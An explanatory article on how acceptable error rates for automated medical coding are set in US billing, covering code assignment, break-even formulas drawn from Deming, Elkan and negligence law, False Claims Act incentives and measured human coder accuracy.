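# How acceptable error rates for automation are set: the record of medical billing and coding

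## How a medical bill is coded, automated and checked

An acceptable error rate is the share of mistakes an organisation will tolerate from a process before it steps in. Every organisation that automates a task ends up with such a rate, whether a manager writes it into a contract or nobody ever states it. One economic claim is that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and receives the savings or revenue from it, usually tolerates errors up to the point where tolerating more would no longer be profitable. That limit may be well above the rate at which errors start to hurt other people.

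Medical billing in the United States is a good place to test the claim because hospitals and insurers have automated parts of the work for decades. Anyone can also work out what a wrong code costs, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, publishes what it pays for each code. Over the same decades, auditors, insurers, hospitals and prosecutors have argued over how many wrong codes are too many.

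A provider (a hospital, clinic or clinician) treats a patient and sends a bill, or claim, to a payer, which may be a private insurer, Medicare, or Medicaid (the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes). The claim consists of codes, with almost no prose, and medical coding is the job of turning the record of a visit or stay into those codes.

### An emergency visit

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain and vomiting. The physician examines her, orders basic blood tests, prescribes a drug, sends her home and writes a note. A coder, who has usually never met the patient, reads the note and picks codes from two systems. ICD-10 codes, from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, record what was wrong with her. CPT codes, maintained by the American Medical Association, record what the physician did and set the price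 on a physician's claim.

Emergency visits have five CPT codes, 99281 to 99285. The lowest covers a visit that may not need a physician. ACEP's *2023 Emergency Department Evaluation and Management Guidelines* (2022) matches the other four to straightforward, low, moderate and high "medical decision making". The coder grades decision making by the problems the physician addressed, the data reviewed, and the risk in managing the patient. A visit qualifies for a level if at least two of the three reach it. Time does not count, and the final diagnosis does not determine the code, since a physician may need an extensive work-up to establish that an alarming symptom is harmless.

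According to advice that ACEP relays, abdominal pain is likely to be at least a moderate problem, so the woman's visit is probably a 99284. If the physician had ordered a CT scan, ACEP's coding committee would expect the problem to rank above moderate. A coder who thought the same note described a minor, localised complaint would choose 99283.

Medicare sets the physician's fee for each code by adding its value units for work, practice expense and malpractice cost, then multiplying the total by a dollar conversion factor, according to CodingIntel's *2026 conversion factor*. The factor is $33.4009 in the American Urological Association's 2026 fee table. The trade newsletter Part B News lists the resulting fees as $69.47 for 99283 and $118.24 for 99284, which works out to 2.08 and 3.54 units. The higher code therefore pays $48.77 more. The hospital bills separately for its own costs.

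Until 2023 coders also counted elements of the patient's history and examination. Decision-making alone now sets the level, a change that affected codes making up roughly 85 percent of a typical emergency physician's value units, according to McKenzie (2023), in *2023 AMA CPT Documentation Guideline Changes for ED E/M Codes 99281-99285*. Not every payer's guidance follows the new rule. In a 2026 tip sheet, the insurer Mountain Health CO-OP tells providers that total time can set the level in the emergency department, and it pairs moderate decision-making with 99283. The woman's 99284 is therefore correct under CPT but one level too high under the insurer's guidance.

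### A hospital stay

When a hospital admits a man on Medicare for four days with influenza and pneumonia, Medicare pays for the stay as a whole. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the method in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024). The hospital reports a principal diagnosis (the main problem requiring inpatient care), up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures. Software uses these to assign the stay to a diagnosis-related group, or DRG. Each DRG has a weight that reflects the average cost of treating such patients, and Medicare multiplies the weight by a base rate.

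Fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, has 768 DRGs, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*. IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary* gives the base rate as $6,848.98 for operating costs and $540.03 for capital. Each 0.1 of DRG weight therefore adds about $739 to the payment, before adjustments for local wages and the type of hospital.

Secondary diagnoses matter because most conditions have two or three DRGs at different severities. Pneumonia has three in the *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, and the split remains in the *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, the version now in force. Pneumonia without complications falls in DRG 195. A secondary diagnosis on Medicare's list of complications and comorbidities moves the stay to DRG 194, and one on the list of major complications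 moves it to DRG 193. If the coder adds acute respiratory failure, a major complication, to the man's claim, that one diagnosis moves his stay from DRG 195 to DRG 193.

The difference in payment can be very large. Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing table lists Medicare's fiscal 2026 weight for a heart transplant as 28.0239 with a major complication and 11.3318 without. At that year's combined base rate of $7,277, those weights give payments of roughly $204,000 and $82,500. The hospital's own costs for the patient do not affect the payment unless they are extraordinarily high, in which case Medicare adds an outlier payment.

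Hospitals and the firms that advise them know this. Optum's *DRG Expert* (2026), a manual for coders, tells readers to check neighbouring groups for one with a higher weight that might apply, and also that the documentation must support the final choice. In its example of a skull fracture, a note that the coma lasted more than an hour instead of less moves the stay to a different set of DRGs with different pay. Medicare revises its lists every year, and the consulting firm Norwood, in *CC/MCC changes in 2027 IPPS final rule*, advises hospitals to look for the newly listed diagnoses and to query physicians when the clinical signs are present.

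None of this has to involve a false statement, but it raises coding intensity, the average severity or complexity of a provider's coded cases, whatever the reason. Medicare has at times adjusted the base rate to account for coding changes "that do not reflect real changes in case-mix", in the words of HHS, the federal health department.

### What other payers do with the same codes

In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays an insurer a monthly sum for each member and pays more for sicker members. It judges sickness largely from the diagnosis codes in members' records. The insurer then pays providers under its own contracts. The insurer can therefore receive more money when a member's record includes an additional diagnosis, but it pays more when a hospital's claim has a better-paid DRG.

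Commercial insurers negotiate their rates, so the cost of the same coding mistake depends on the patient's insurer. For the uncomplicated pneumonia stay, DRG 195, the data vendor PayerPrice's *195 MS DRG fee schedule* shows national averages from $8,497 at Blue Cross Blue Shield and Anthem to $11,007 at Aetna.

### From fixed rules to agents

The oldest automation applies fixed rules. Medicare's claims system runs each hospital claim through a code editor, which validates the ICD-10 codes, and a grouper, which computes the DRG. According to HHS, both select the right version by the date of discharge. These rules catch invalid codes but cannot catch a valid code for a condition the patient never had, because they do not check codes against the clinical note.

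Later software reads the note and suggests codes, which a human coder accepts or changes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a July briefing from Congress's audit office, describes these tools as already in widespread use. In autonomous coding, the software assigns the codes and sends the claim without a human coder. GAO describes the generative and agentic versions as new, and repeats one developer's report that its product exceeded 95 percent accuracy at a five-hospital system and cut emergency coding costs by more than $1 million a year.

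Ambient scribes work earlier in the process, recording the conversation between clinician and patient and drafting the note, which the clinician is supposed to review. A scribe can affect the bill without assigning any codes, because the coder works from the note. GAO points out that some products do not keep the recording or transcript, which leaves a reviewer with nothing to compare the note against.

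AI tools also handle exchanges between providers and insurers. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) draws on a January workshop with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology firms and federal agencies. It reports that providers use AI to write justifications, fill in forms and generate appeals when an insurer requires approval before treatment, and that insurers use AI to sort and evaluate the requests. Several participants described "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages behind a single request. Some insurers also run algorithms that downcode, replacing a billed code with a lower-paying one. An agent that codes a visit, submits the claim and contests a refusal would combine tasks that separate tools already perform. Neither GAO nor the Peterson Health Technology Institute counts how many claims now go from note to payer without human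 review.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute calls AI scribes and automated coding tools standard across health systems, and cites a survey in which every large system had adopted AI for documentation. GAO cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose only from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. Both can be true because a health system counts as an adopter even if most of its clinicians never use the tool. Small, rural and independent providers are less likely to have these tools.

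### What can go wrong

Overcoding means billing a code that pays more than the record supports, such as 99284 for a visit whose note describes a 99283. ("Upcoding" means the same but usually implies intent.) Undercoding is the reverse, as when the coder misses the man's respiratory failure and his stay remains in DRG 195.

A code is unsupported when the patient's record lacks evidence for it. The patient may have had the condition, but if nobody documented it, the payer can refuse to pay or ask for its money back. Medicare counts such a payment as improper, a category that covers payments that broke programme rules or lacked the documents to show they were right, whether or not fraud was involved.

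Payers also make errors. A wrongful denial is a refusal to pay a claim that the payer owes. Downcoding can be a fair correction or a mistake, and the only way to tell is to check the clinical note. A provider's coding error rate doesn't include payer errors, so a hospital with excellent coders can still lose money because of a payer's faulty software.

### Counting the same ten claims four ways

In a hypothetical batch, a group of emergency physicians sends Medicare ten claims, each with one visit code and three diagnosis codes, or 40 codes in all. Six claims use visit code 99284 and four use 99283, so the batch pays $987.32. A careful reviewer then rereads the notes and finds that two of the 99284 claims should have been 99283, and one of the 99283 claims should have been 99284. A fourth claim has the right visit code but two wrong diagnosis codes, which do not change the payment.

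| What the reviewer counts | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 5 wrong out of 40 | 12.5% |
| Claims | 4 with any error out of 10 | 40% |
| Gross dollars | $97.54 over plus $48.77 under, out of $987.32 | 14.8% |
| Net dollars | $97.54 over minus $48.77 under, out of $987.32 | 4.9% |

Each measure can mislead. The rate per code can fall without any improvement in the work. If every claim had carried ten diagnosis codes instead of three, the same five mistakes would give a rate of 4.5 percent. The claim rate counts a harmless slip in a diagnosis code the same as an overcharge. The gross dollar measure counts overcharges and undercharges alike.

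The net error rate can fall even as the coding gets worse. Suppose one more of the 99283 claims should have been a 99284. Half the claims would then be wrong and the gross rate would rise to 19.8 percent, but the overcharges and undercharges would cancel, bringing the net rate to zero. Medicare would pay the right amount in total, but the two overcharged patients would each pay $9.75 too much if they owe the usual 20 percent share of the Medicare fee.

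The developer's figure of 95 percent is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that 95 percent of codes are correct, and errors are independent, nearly one in five claims with four codes would contain at least one error. If it means that 95 percent of claims are correct, one in twenty would.

So a physician group could report this batch as about 95 percent accurate, measured by net dollars, while an insurer's reviewer could look at the same ten notes and report that 40 percent of the claims were wrong. Both calculations would be correct. Who decides how many of these errors are acceptable, and by what calculation?

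## The break-even error rate and how to calculate it

An organisation that accepts some errors is trading the cost of preventing a mistake against the cost of letting it through, whether or not anyone calculates the two. Factories made this calculation long before anyone automated medical coding. The simplest version comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose lectures shaped quality control in post-war Japanese industry.

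### Deming's inspection rule

Deming, in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis* (1986), considers a company that buys parts and builds them into a product. Testing one part on arrival costs k1. If a bad part goes into the product, the company has to take the product apart, repair it and test it again, which costs k2. A fraction p of the parts are bad.

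Testing every part costs k1 per part, plus p × k to replace the bad ones, where k is the cost of finding a good replacement. Testing nothing costs p × (k2 + k), because the company then repairs every product that contains a bad part and still needs the replacement. The term p × k appears in both sums and cancels. The company therefore spends least by testing every part when

p > k1 / k2

and by testing none when p is lower. Deming calls k1/k2 the break-even quality. Testing half the parts is never the cheapest choice, because if testing one part saves money on average, so does testing the next.

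SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, teaches the rule with playing cards. Players deal 15 cards to represent a delivery of parts and treat clubs as defective, so 25 percent of the parts are defective on average. If testing a card costs $1 and a missed club costs $10, the break-even rate is 10 percent, and testing every card is cheaper than testing none, at about $20 compared with $42.50. If testing a card costs $2 and a missed club costs $5, the break-even rate is 40 percent, and testing none is cheaper at the same defect rate, at $28.75 compared with $40.

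One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost 100 times as much as the test, so the break-even rate was 1 percent. Only one or two circuits in 10,000 were bad, or about 0.015 percent. Deming calculated that the tests wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, which was almost 10 percent of the cost of making it.

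William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, gave Deming an example closer to billing. Checking a transaction in one section cost 25 cents, and correcting an error later cost $500 on average, so the break-even error rate was one in 2,000. The section could not get its error rate below about one in 1,000, so the bank would spend least by checking every transaction.

### Where the rule breaks down

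Deming's rule requires a defect rate that stays steady apart from chance variation. When the rate swings unpredictably, past averages are of little use for predicting the next delivery, and Deming turns to a cruder procedure by Joyce Orsini. A company tests everything if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as a test, and nothing if it costs less than 10 times as much. In between, it tests 200 items from each delivery and checks the rest only if it finds a defect. Even where the rule favours no testing, Deming wants the company to keep inspecting some incoming items.

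Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, applied the rule to several cases from manufacturing and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. In several of them, though, the process never improved enough to make full inspection unnecessary.

The basic rule also assumes that a test finds every defect. Deming did not think this was true of office work, where a checker may find only half of the errors, or two in three at best. If checking catches a share c of errors, the break-even rate rises from k1/k2 to k1/(c × k2). In Latzko's bank, a checker who found half of the errors would raise the break-even rate from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. That equals the section's actual error rate, so checking everything would cost the same as checking nothing.

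The cost of a missed defect is the hardest number to find. Deming concedes that repair is only a small part of the cost once a product reaches a customer, and that nobody can estimate the business lost when customers are unhappy. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula logically unimpeachable but says that damage to the company's reputation dominates the cost and is hard to quantify.

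Both writers assume a customer who notices the defect and buys elsewhere, but few patients choose an emergency department for its coding accuracy. In Deming's factory, the company also tests the finished product before shipping it, so it always bears the cost of a bad part it chose not to test. A provider has no equivalent test. A claim with the wrong code usually looks like a correct one, and the provider may never hear about the mistake, in which case some or all of k2 falls on somebody else.

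### Replacing a coder with software

The decision to replace a human coder involves the same kind of comparison. Let h be the cost of having a human code one claim and m the cost of having software do it. Let e_h and e_m be the shares of claims that each gets wrong, and d the deployer's average cost for a wrong claim, counting the harmless slips as well as the expensive ones. The human costs the deployer h + e_h × d per claim and the software costs m + e_m × d. The software is cheaper when

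e_m < e_h + (h − m) / d

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a human costs $6 per claim and makes errors in 5 percent of claims, that software costs $1 per claim, and that each error costs the deployer $25 in rework and lost revenue. The break-even rate is 5% + $5/$25, or 25 percent. At that rate either method costs $7.25 per claim, so the deployer could accept software that made five times as many errors as its human coders without losing money.

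Suppose each error costs $100 in total. The deployer still pays $25, and the payer and the patient bear the other $75 in wrong payments, disputes and wasted time. With $100 in the formula, the break-even rate is 5% + $5/$100, or 10%.

Software that gets 15 percent of claims wrong falls between the two limits. On 100,000 claims, it saves the deployer $250,000 compared with human coders, but its additional errors cost other people $750,000. The deployer has a sound business case for using it, even though the combined result is a $500,000 loss.

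| Cost per error used in the formula | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| $10 | 55% |
| $25 | 25% |
| $50 | 15% |
| $100 | 10% |
| $500 | 6% |

As long as software is cheaper than a human, the break-even error rate is higher than the human error rate, even if the calculation includes everyone's costs. So a deployer that accepts more errors from software than from its staff is not necessarily pushing costs onto others. In the example, an error rate of 8 percent would leave society better off overall, although the patients whose bills were wrong might be worse off.

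Integrating the software may be expensive, and that cost, spread over the deployer's claims, lowers the break-even error rate. If integration costs $200,000, it adds $2 to each of 100,000 claims, and the break-even rate falls from 25 to 17 percent. Spread over a million claims, it adds 20 cents to each, and the rate is about 24 percent. A large health system can therefore tolerate a higher error rate than a small clinic can.

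Software may also repeat one mistake on thousands of claims, whereas human coders make scattered mistakes. A payer may be more likely to notice a repeated mistake and more eager to recover the money. If a software error costs the deployer $50 and a human error still costs $25, the break-even rate drops to 12.5 percent.

The break-even rate is a maximum, and a sensible deployer would usually aim below it. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point saves the deployer 1 percent of d, or 25 cents per claim in the example. The deployer should keep improving the software until the next one-point cut would cost more than that. If the full $100 cost of an error is counted, a one-point cut is worth up to $1 per claim. A cut that costs between 25 cents and $1 per claim is therefore worth making for society but not for the deployer.

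### Errors that pay the deployer

In the calculation so far, errors cost the deployer money. Overcoding brings money in. Suppose that software bills 99284 for a visit that should have been 99283, and the payer overpays by G. The payer catches the error with probability q and asks for the money back. The deployer's expected cost is

−G × (1 − q)

which is negative, meaning a gain, unless the payer catches every single error. For an overpayment of $50, close to the real difference between those two codes, and a 10 percent chance of detection, the deployer gains $45 on average. With certain detection it would merely break even. Repayment alone therefore cannot deter overcoding, however good the audits are, although the cost of answering an audit helps a little. If handling each detected error cost the deployer $25, overcoding would stop paying once payers caught two-thirds of it.

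If errors earn the deployer $45 on average, a more accurate system is less profitable, other things being equal. Software that cut overcoding from 5 percent of claims to zero would cost the deployer $2.25 per claim in lost overpayments. The $5 saving on labour would cover that in the example, but if the software cost as much as the human coder, the deployer would lose money by adopting it.

Most systems overcode some claims and undercode others. Suppose half of the errors are overpayments that each gain the deployer $45, and half are undercoded claims that each cost it $50. The average error then costs only $2.50, and the formula gives a break-even rate of 205 percent, so no possible error rate would make the software more expensive than a human coder. The net-dollar measure of accuracy also hides errors by offsetting overpayments against underpayments. The deployer could gain even more by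 correcting only the undercoded claims.

An economist would cancel out the $50 overpayment when calculating whether society is richer, because the provider gains exactly what the payer loses. But the overpayment counts when judging whether errors hurt others, because the payer is still $50 poorer.

### Triple damages and a penalty per claim

The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, makes overpayments much riskier. A provider that knowingly submits a false claim to Medicare owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty for each claim. The Department of Justice's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustments for 2025* (2025) set the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619. Agencies normally raise such penalties every January, but the White House budget director cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had prevented the release of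 price data for October 2025 (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The 2025 amounts therefore still apply.

If F is the penalty per claim, the deployer keeps G for certain and pays 3G + F with probability q. The overpayment stops being profitable when

q = G / (3G + F)

For a $50 overpayment and the lowest penalty, the break-even chance of paying the full penalty is $50 divided by $14,458, or about 0.35 percent (one in 290).

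| Overpayment | Break-even chance, lowest penalty | Break-even chance, highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (emergency visit one level too high) | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| $5,000 | 17% | 11% |
| $121,500 (heart transplant with an unsupported major complication) | 32% | 31% |

The fixed penalty is much larger than a small overpayment, but it adds little to the triple damages on a very large one. As the overpayment grows, the break-even chance of detection approaches one in three. Unless auditors check expensive claims much more closely, the law deters a $50 error far more strongly than a $121,500 one.

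The penalty applies only if the government proves that the provider acted "knowingly," a term the law defines. So q in this formula is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of proof. Suppose auditors find 10 percent of $50 overpayments and the government proves knowledge in one of every 100 cases they find. The provider then pays the full penalty 0.1 percent of the time and only repays the money 9.9 percent of the time. On average, it still keeps $30.59 of each $50. The government would have to prove knowledge in about three of every 100 detected cases to remove the profit.

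These are averages, and a provider that is penalized would owe far more than the average. A provider that overbills 10,000 claims by $50 each gains $500,000 and risks owing about $145 million. If the chance of paying that is 0.1 percent, the expected cost is $145,000, but few managers would treat a small chance of bankruptcy as an ordinary business expense. Software that repeats a mistake also concentrates the risk, since an auditor who finds one instance can find the rest. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, so increasing a penalty beyond its total assets does not deter it further.

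### Which claims to send to a human

If the software can estimate how likely it is to be wrong on a particular claim, the deployer can send the doubtful claims to a person and let the software handle the rest.

Let p be the estimated probability of an error on the claim, r the cost of a human review and c the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Without a review, the expected cost of an error is p × d. With one, the deployer pays r and still expects to lose p × (1 − c) × d from errors that the reviewer misses. Review pays when

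p > r / (c × d)

This is Deming's rule, adjusted for imperfect checkers and applied one claim at a time. Suppose a review costs $3 and the reviewer catches two-thirds of errors, the best that Deming expected from office checkers. If an error costs $25, the deployer should review any claim with more than an 18 percent chance of being wrong. If it costs the full $100, the threshold falls to 4.5 percent.

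Suppose the software gives 700 claims a 2 percent chance of error, 200 a 10 percent chance and 100 a 30 percent chance. If those estimates are right, about 64 of the 1,000 claims are wrong before any review.

| | Threshold of 18% | Threshold of 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong claims sent out | 44 | about 31 |
| Cost to the deployer | $1,400 | $1,667 |
| Cost to everyone | $4,700 | $3,967 |

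With the higher threshold, the deployer saves $267 and everyone together loses $733. The deployer could also truthfully report that fewer than 5 percent of its claims went out with an error, but that average would not show that 200 claims with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong went out without review.

In computer science, the general version of this problem is called cost-sensitive classification. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends listing the cost of each possible action in each possible state of the world, then choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. That action may assume something that is probably false. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more. For the same reason, a deployer can reasonably review a claim that is probably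 correct.

Elkan derives the probability at which to switch from one of two actions to the other. Applying his formula here requires four costs. Sending a correct claim costs nothing extra, and sending a wrong one costs d. Reviewing a correct claim costs r, and reviewing a wrong one costs r + (1 − c) × d. The threshold is the extra cost of reviewing a correct claim, r, divided by the sum of r and the amount review saves on a wrong one, c × d − r. The r terms in the denominator cancel, leaving r / (c × d), the same threshold as before.

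Elkan also allows costs to vary from case to case. An error on a hospital stay may cost thousands of dollars. If review costs $30 and an error costs the deployer $2,000, the threshold falls to 2.25 percent, so the deployer should review expensive claims even when an error is much less likely.

The method works only if a mistake costs more than a correct answer. Elkan calls this a reasonableness condition and shows that when it fails for one type of mistake, the cheapest policy is to give the same answer every time. It fails for overcoding when the provider only has to repay the excess. A provider choosing between codes 99283 and 99284 loses $48.77 if it bills too low and gains money on average if it bills too high, so its cheapest policy is to bill 99284 for every visit. If the expected penalty made an overcoded visit cost the provider a net $10, it would still gain by billing 99284 whenever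 the chance that the code was right exceeded 17 percent. Larger penalties would raise this threshold, which would reach 50 percent if mistakes in either direction cost the same.

Even carefully built cost tables can mislead. Elkan criticises a widely used loan dataset that lists different costs for refusing a loan depending on whether the applicant would have repaid, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The mistake comes from measuring lost profits against one baseline and lost principal against another. A provider makes a similar mistake if it counts revenue lost to undercoding as a cost but records revenue gained from overcoding as zero. Its accounts then show overcoding as harmless, when on the same baseline it is income that the provider may have to return.

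The other weak point is inaccurate probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and once very common type of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Such a system might give a 1 percent chance of error for claims that are wrong 10 percent of the time, and the routing rule would let them all through. The remedy is to set the threshold by testing, with humans reviewing some of the claims that the software rates as unlikely to be wrong. If the error rate keeps shifting, the deployer must return to Orsini's fallback, where the result also depends on whose costs count. An error that costs the deployer $25 is about eight times as expensive as a $3 review, so Orsini's procedure calls for no inspection. At $100, the error is 33 times as expensive, and the procedure calls for sampling.

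Deming preferred another check for critical work, in which two people do the job independently and a machine compares the results. If each person made one error in 1,000, Deming expected the combined error rate to be far below one in a million, because they would rarely make the same mistake. Two copies of the same coding software would not give this protection, because they would tend to make the same mistakes on the same notes.

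### If the deployer paid for every error

A strong objection to treating break-even as a problem is that the deployer's profit motive is harmless when the deployer pays the full cost. In every example above, the deployer's limit differs from the limit that suits everyone only because the deployer pays $25 of a $100 cost. If it paid the whole $100, the same calculation and the same profit motive would lead it to choose the 10 percent limit and the 4.5 percent review threshold.

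A famous version of this idea in American accident law comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge was partly liable for the damage. Pandya's *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* describes the approach that grew out of the case, in which a careful party takes a precaution if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. This is usually written as a formula: a party that skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss.

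The same arithmetic applies to coding. If a claim has a 10 percent chance of error, a $3 review that catches two-thirds of errors prevents an expected loss of $6.67, counting everyone's costs. Skipping the review would therefore be negligent under Hand's approach. But the review saves the deployer only $1.67, less than it costs, so the deployer skips it. A rule that made careless deployers pay for all the resulting harm would give them a reason to do the review.

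Feldman and Kim (2002), in *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, show that the rule Hand stated in 1947 differs from the modern version, which compares the cost of a little more care with the loss it prevents. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes a more damaging criticism of the formula: an injurer who takes every worthwhile precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so too much of the risky activity will take place. In the batch of 1,000 claims, about 31 errors remained after every claim worth reviewing had been reviewed. They would cost other people about $2,300, and a careful deployer would owe none of it. Automation would therefore look $2.30 per claim cheaper than it was, and some organisations would automate when they should not.

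Strict liability closes that gap by making the deployer pay for all the harm its activity causes, whether or not it was careful. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, an introduction to the economic analysis of law, compares the two standards by how well they minimise the combined cost of injuries and precautions. That goal comes largely from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. For a coding error, that is usually the deployer, which has the clinical note, chooses the software and can test it, while the patient has little way of checking the codes on the bill.

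Calabresi's work developed alongside a school of legal economics that Ronald Coase led, according to Hackney (2014). Coase argued that if people could bargain at no cost, they would reach an efficient arrangement whoever was liable at the start. An insurer that loses money on a hospital's coding errors, for example, could offer better rates in exchange for more checking. Insurers and hospitals do negotiate contracts, which is a serious reason to expect the error limit between them to be reasonable, but a patient brought in by ambulance has no chance to bargain.

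Making the deployer pay for errors is harder when most of them go undetected. Gary Becker's economic theory of punishment, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the penalty. In the simplest version of the theory, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay it, so a rare penalty must be larger than the harm. If an overcoded visit costs the payer and the patient a total of $100 and the provider has a 10 percent chance of being penalized, the penalty should be $1,000. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) surveys the literature on how governments should detect and punish violations.

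Becker's reasoning also sets an upper limit on the expected penalty. The lowest False Claims Act liability for a $50 overpayment is $14,458. A provider with a 0.69 percent chance of paying it has an expected liability of about $100, which matches a harm of $100. If the chance is much higher, the provider has a reason to spend more on preventing errors than the errors cost, or to undercode on purpose to avoid liability. Deployers may then tolerate fewer errors than would be best for everyone.

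Even a deployer that counted every cost could leave some people badly off. At the full-cost limit of 10 percent, the software makes five more errors per 100 claims than the human coders. The deployer saves $375 on those 100 claims and other people lose $375, so the total breaks even, but one patient might bear most of the loss. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes comparing burdens and losses person by person, starting with the largest individual burden and the largest individual expected loss. By that test, a small saving per claim might not justify leaving one patient with a large debt.

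The dispute is therefore over how large the gap is between d and the full cost of an error, and when audits, contracts and penalties close it. If they close it, a profit-seeking deployer will choose about the same limit as a careful regulator would. If they don't, its choices should differ from the regulator's, most clearly in that it will search for undercoded claims that cost it $50 and leave uncorrected the overcoded claims that earn it $50.

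## How accurate human coders and coding software are

The break-even formula needs two error rates, one for the software and one for the people it would replace. American coding managers usually assume that human coders have an error rate of 5 percent or less, because the industry expects at least 95 percent accuracy. Reviewers who recode the same records usually find error rates above 5 percent, and expert coders often disagree about which codes are right.

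### Where the 95 percent target comes from

People in the industry disagree about who set the target. HFMA's *A best-practice approach to coding, coding quality and compliance improves reimbursement* attributes it to AHIMA, the American Health Information Management Association, which certifies coders. Geretz's *Autonomous Coding* (2026), written for the software vendor Nym, attributes it to both AHIMA and AAPC, another certifying body. Bassett interviewed auditors and consultants for *The Value of Error Reports* (2012), a trade magazine article. One traced the target to the federal health department's inspector general, who she said accepted an error rate of 5 percent or lower. Another said there was "really no standard in place".

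The inspector general uses a 5 percent figure as a trigger for further review, not as a limit on coding errors. Providers that settle fraud allegations often sign a corporate integrity agreement, which requires regular reviews of their claims. Under the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Frequently Asked Questions Related to OIG Corporate Integrity Agreements*, the reviewer first checks a random sample of 50 claims. If the net overpayment reaches 5 percent of the dollars in the sample, the reviewer must check a larger sample and look for the faults in the billing system that caused the errors. Because the trigger depends on net dollars rather than the number of wrong claims, a sample with the same mix of errors as the ten emergency claims counted earlier would just avoid the larger review, even though 40 percent of its claims were wrong.

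The office introduced this trigger around 2001 to limit the cost of auditing, citing the "potential financial impact" of its earlier review methods. The provider must still repay every overpayment it finds. It must also report the gross total each year, because the office considers the net figure a poor guide to billing problems.

Neither Bassett's interviewees nor the inspector general's office bases the 5 percent on any measurement of what wrong codes cost patients or payers. Managers who want a bigger budget for accuracy argue from the hospital's own costs, which are the deployer's side of the break-even calculation. ICD10monitor's *ICD-10 Coding* advises them to tell executives that each disputed DRG takes about 100 minutes of staff time to research and defend. 3M's guide for hospitals recommends 95 percent accuracy for both codes and payments but treats payment accuracy as more important.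 None of these sources calculates the 95 percent target from the hospital's costs, so it seems to be a convention.

Organisations also apply the standard loosely. One of Bassett's consultants said that in 27 years only about five of her clients had achieved it. When Maynard (2025), in *Auditing policies*, asked other medical schools' compliance officers for their standards, one replied that theirs was 90 percent. Anyone who reached it was audited again after twelve months, and anyone who scored between 70 and 89 after seven months. One coder described an employer that started each chart at 100 points, took off one point per error and set the passing mark at 95. Coders had to pass 80 percent of 25 charts, so a coder could make five errors in each of 20 charts, and any number in the other five, and still pass.

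Clients can also negotiate what counts as an error. According to RACmonitor's *Coding Compliance*, auditors normally count a visit code that is one level too high or too low as an error, but some clients ask them not to, which raises the accuracy rate. The article recommends agreeing on this before the audit starts.

### How often human coders are right

The best evidence on hospital stays comes from reviewers who recoded the records. For the HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), specialists recoded 7,050 Medicare stays at 239 hospitals and found the wrong DRG in 20.8 percent of them. Smaller hospitals made significantly more errors. Of the errors, 61.7 percent overpaid the hospital, whereas about half would be expected to if errors were neutral. This imbalance added $308 million, or 1.9 percent, to Medicare's payments under the DRG system. The Office of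 Inspector General later reported that a follow-up on 1988 discharges, in which reviewers could not see the hospital's codes, found an error rate of 14.7 percent.

Managers reported much lower error rates when researchers simply asked them. In *Benchmarking variation in coding accuracy across the United States* (2003), about 87 percent said that fewer than 5 percent of their records contained an error large enough to change the DRG. Coding may have improved in the intervening 15 years, but managers can't know their error rate without recoding the records. After hospitals switched to ICD-10 in October 2015, a consulting firm manually reviewed Maryland hospital records and recommended changes to 16 percent of cases, according to *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*. That figure includes changes that would not affect the DRG.

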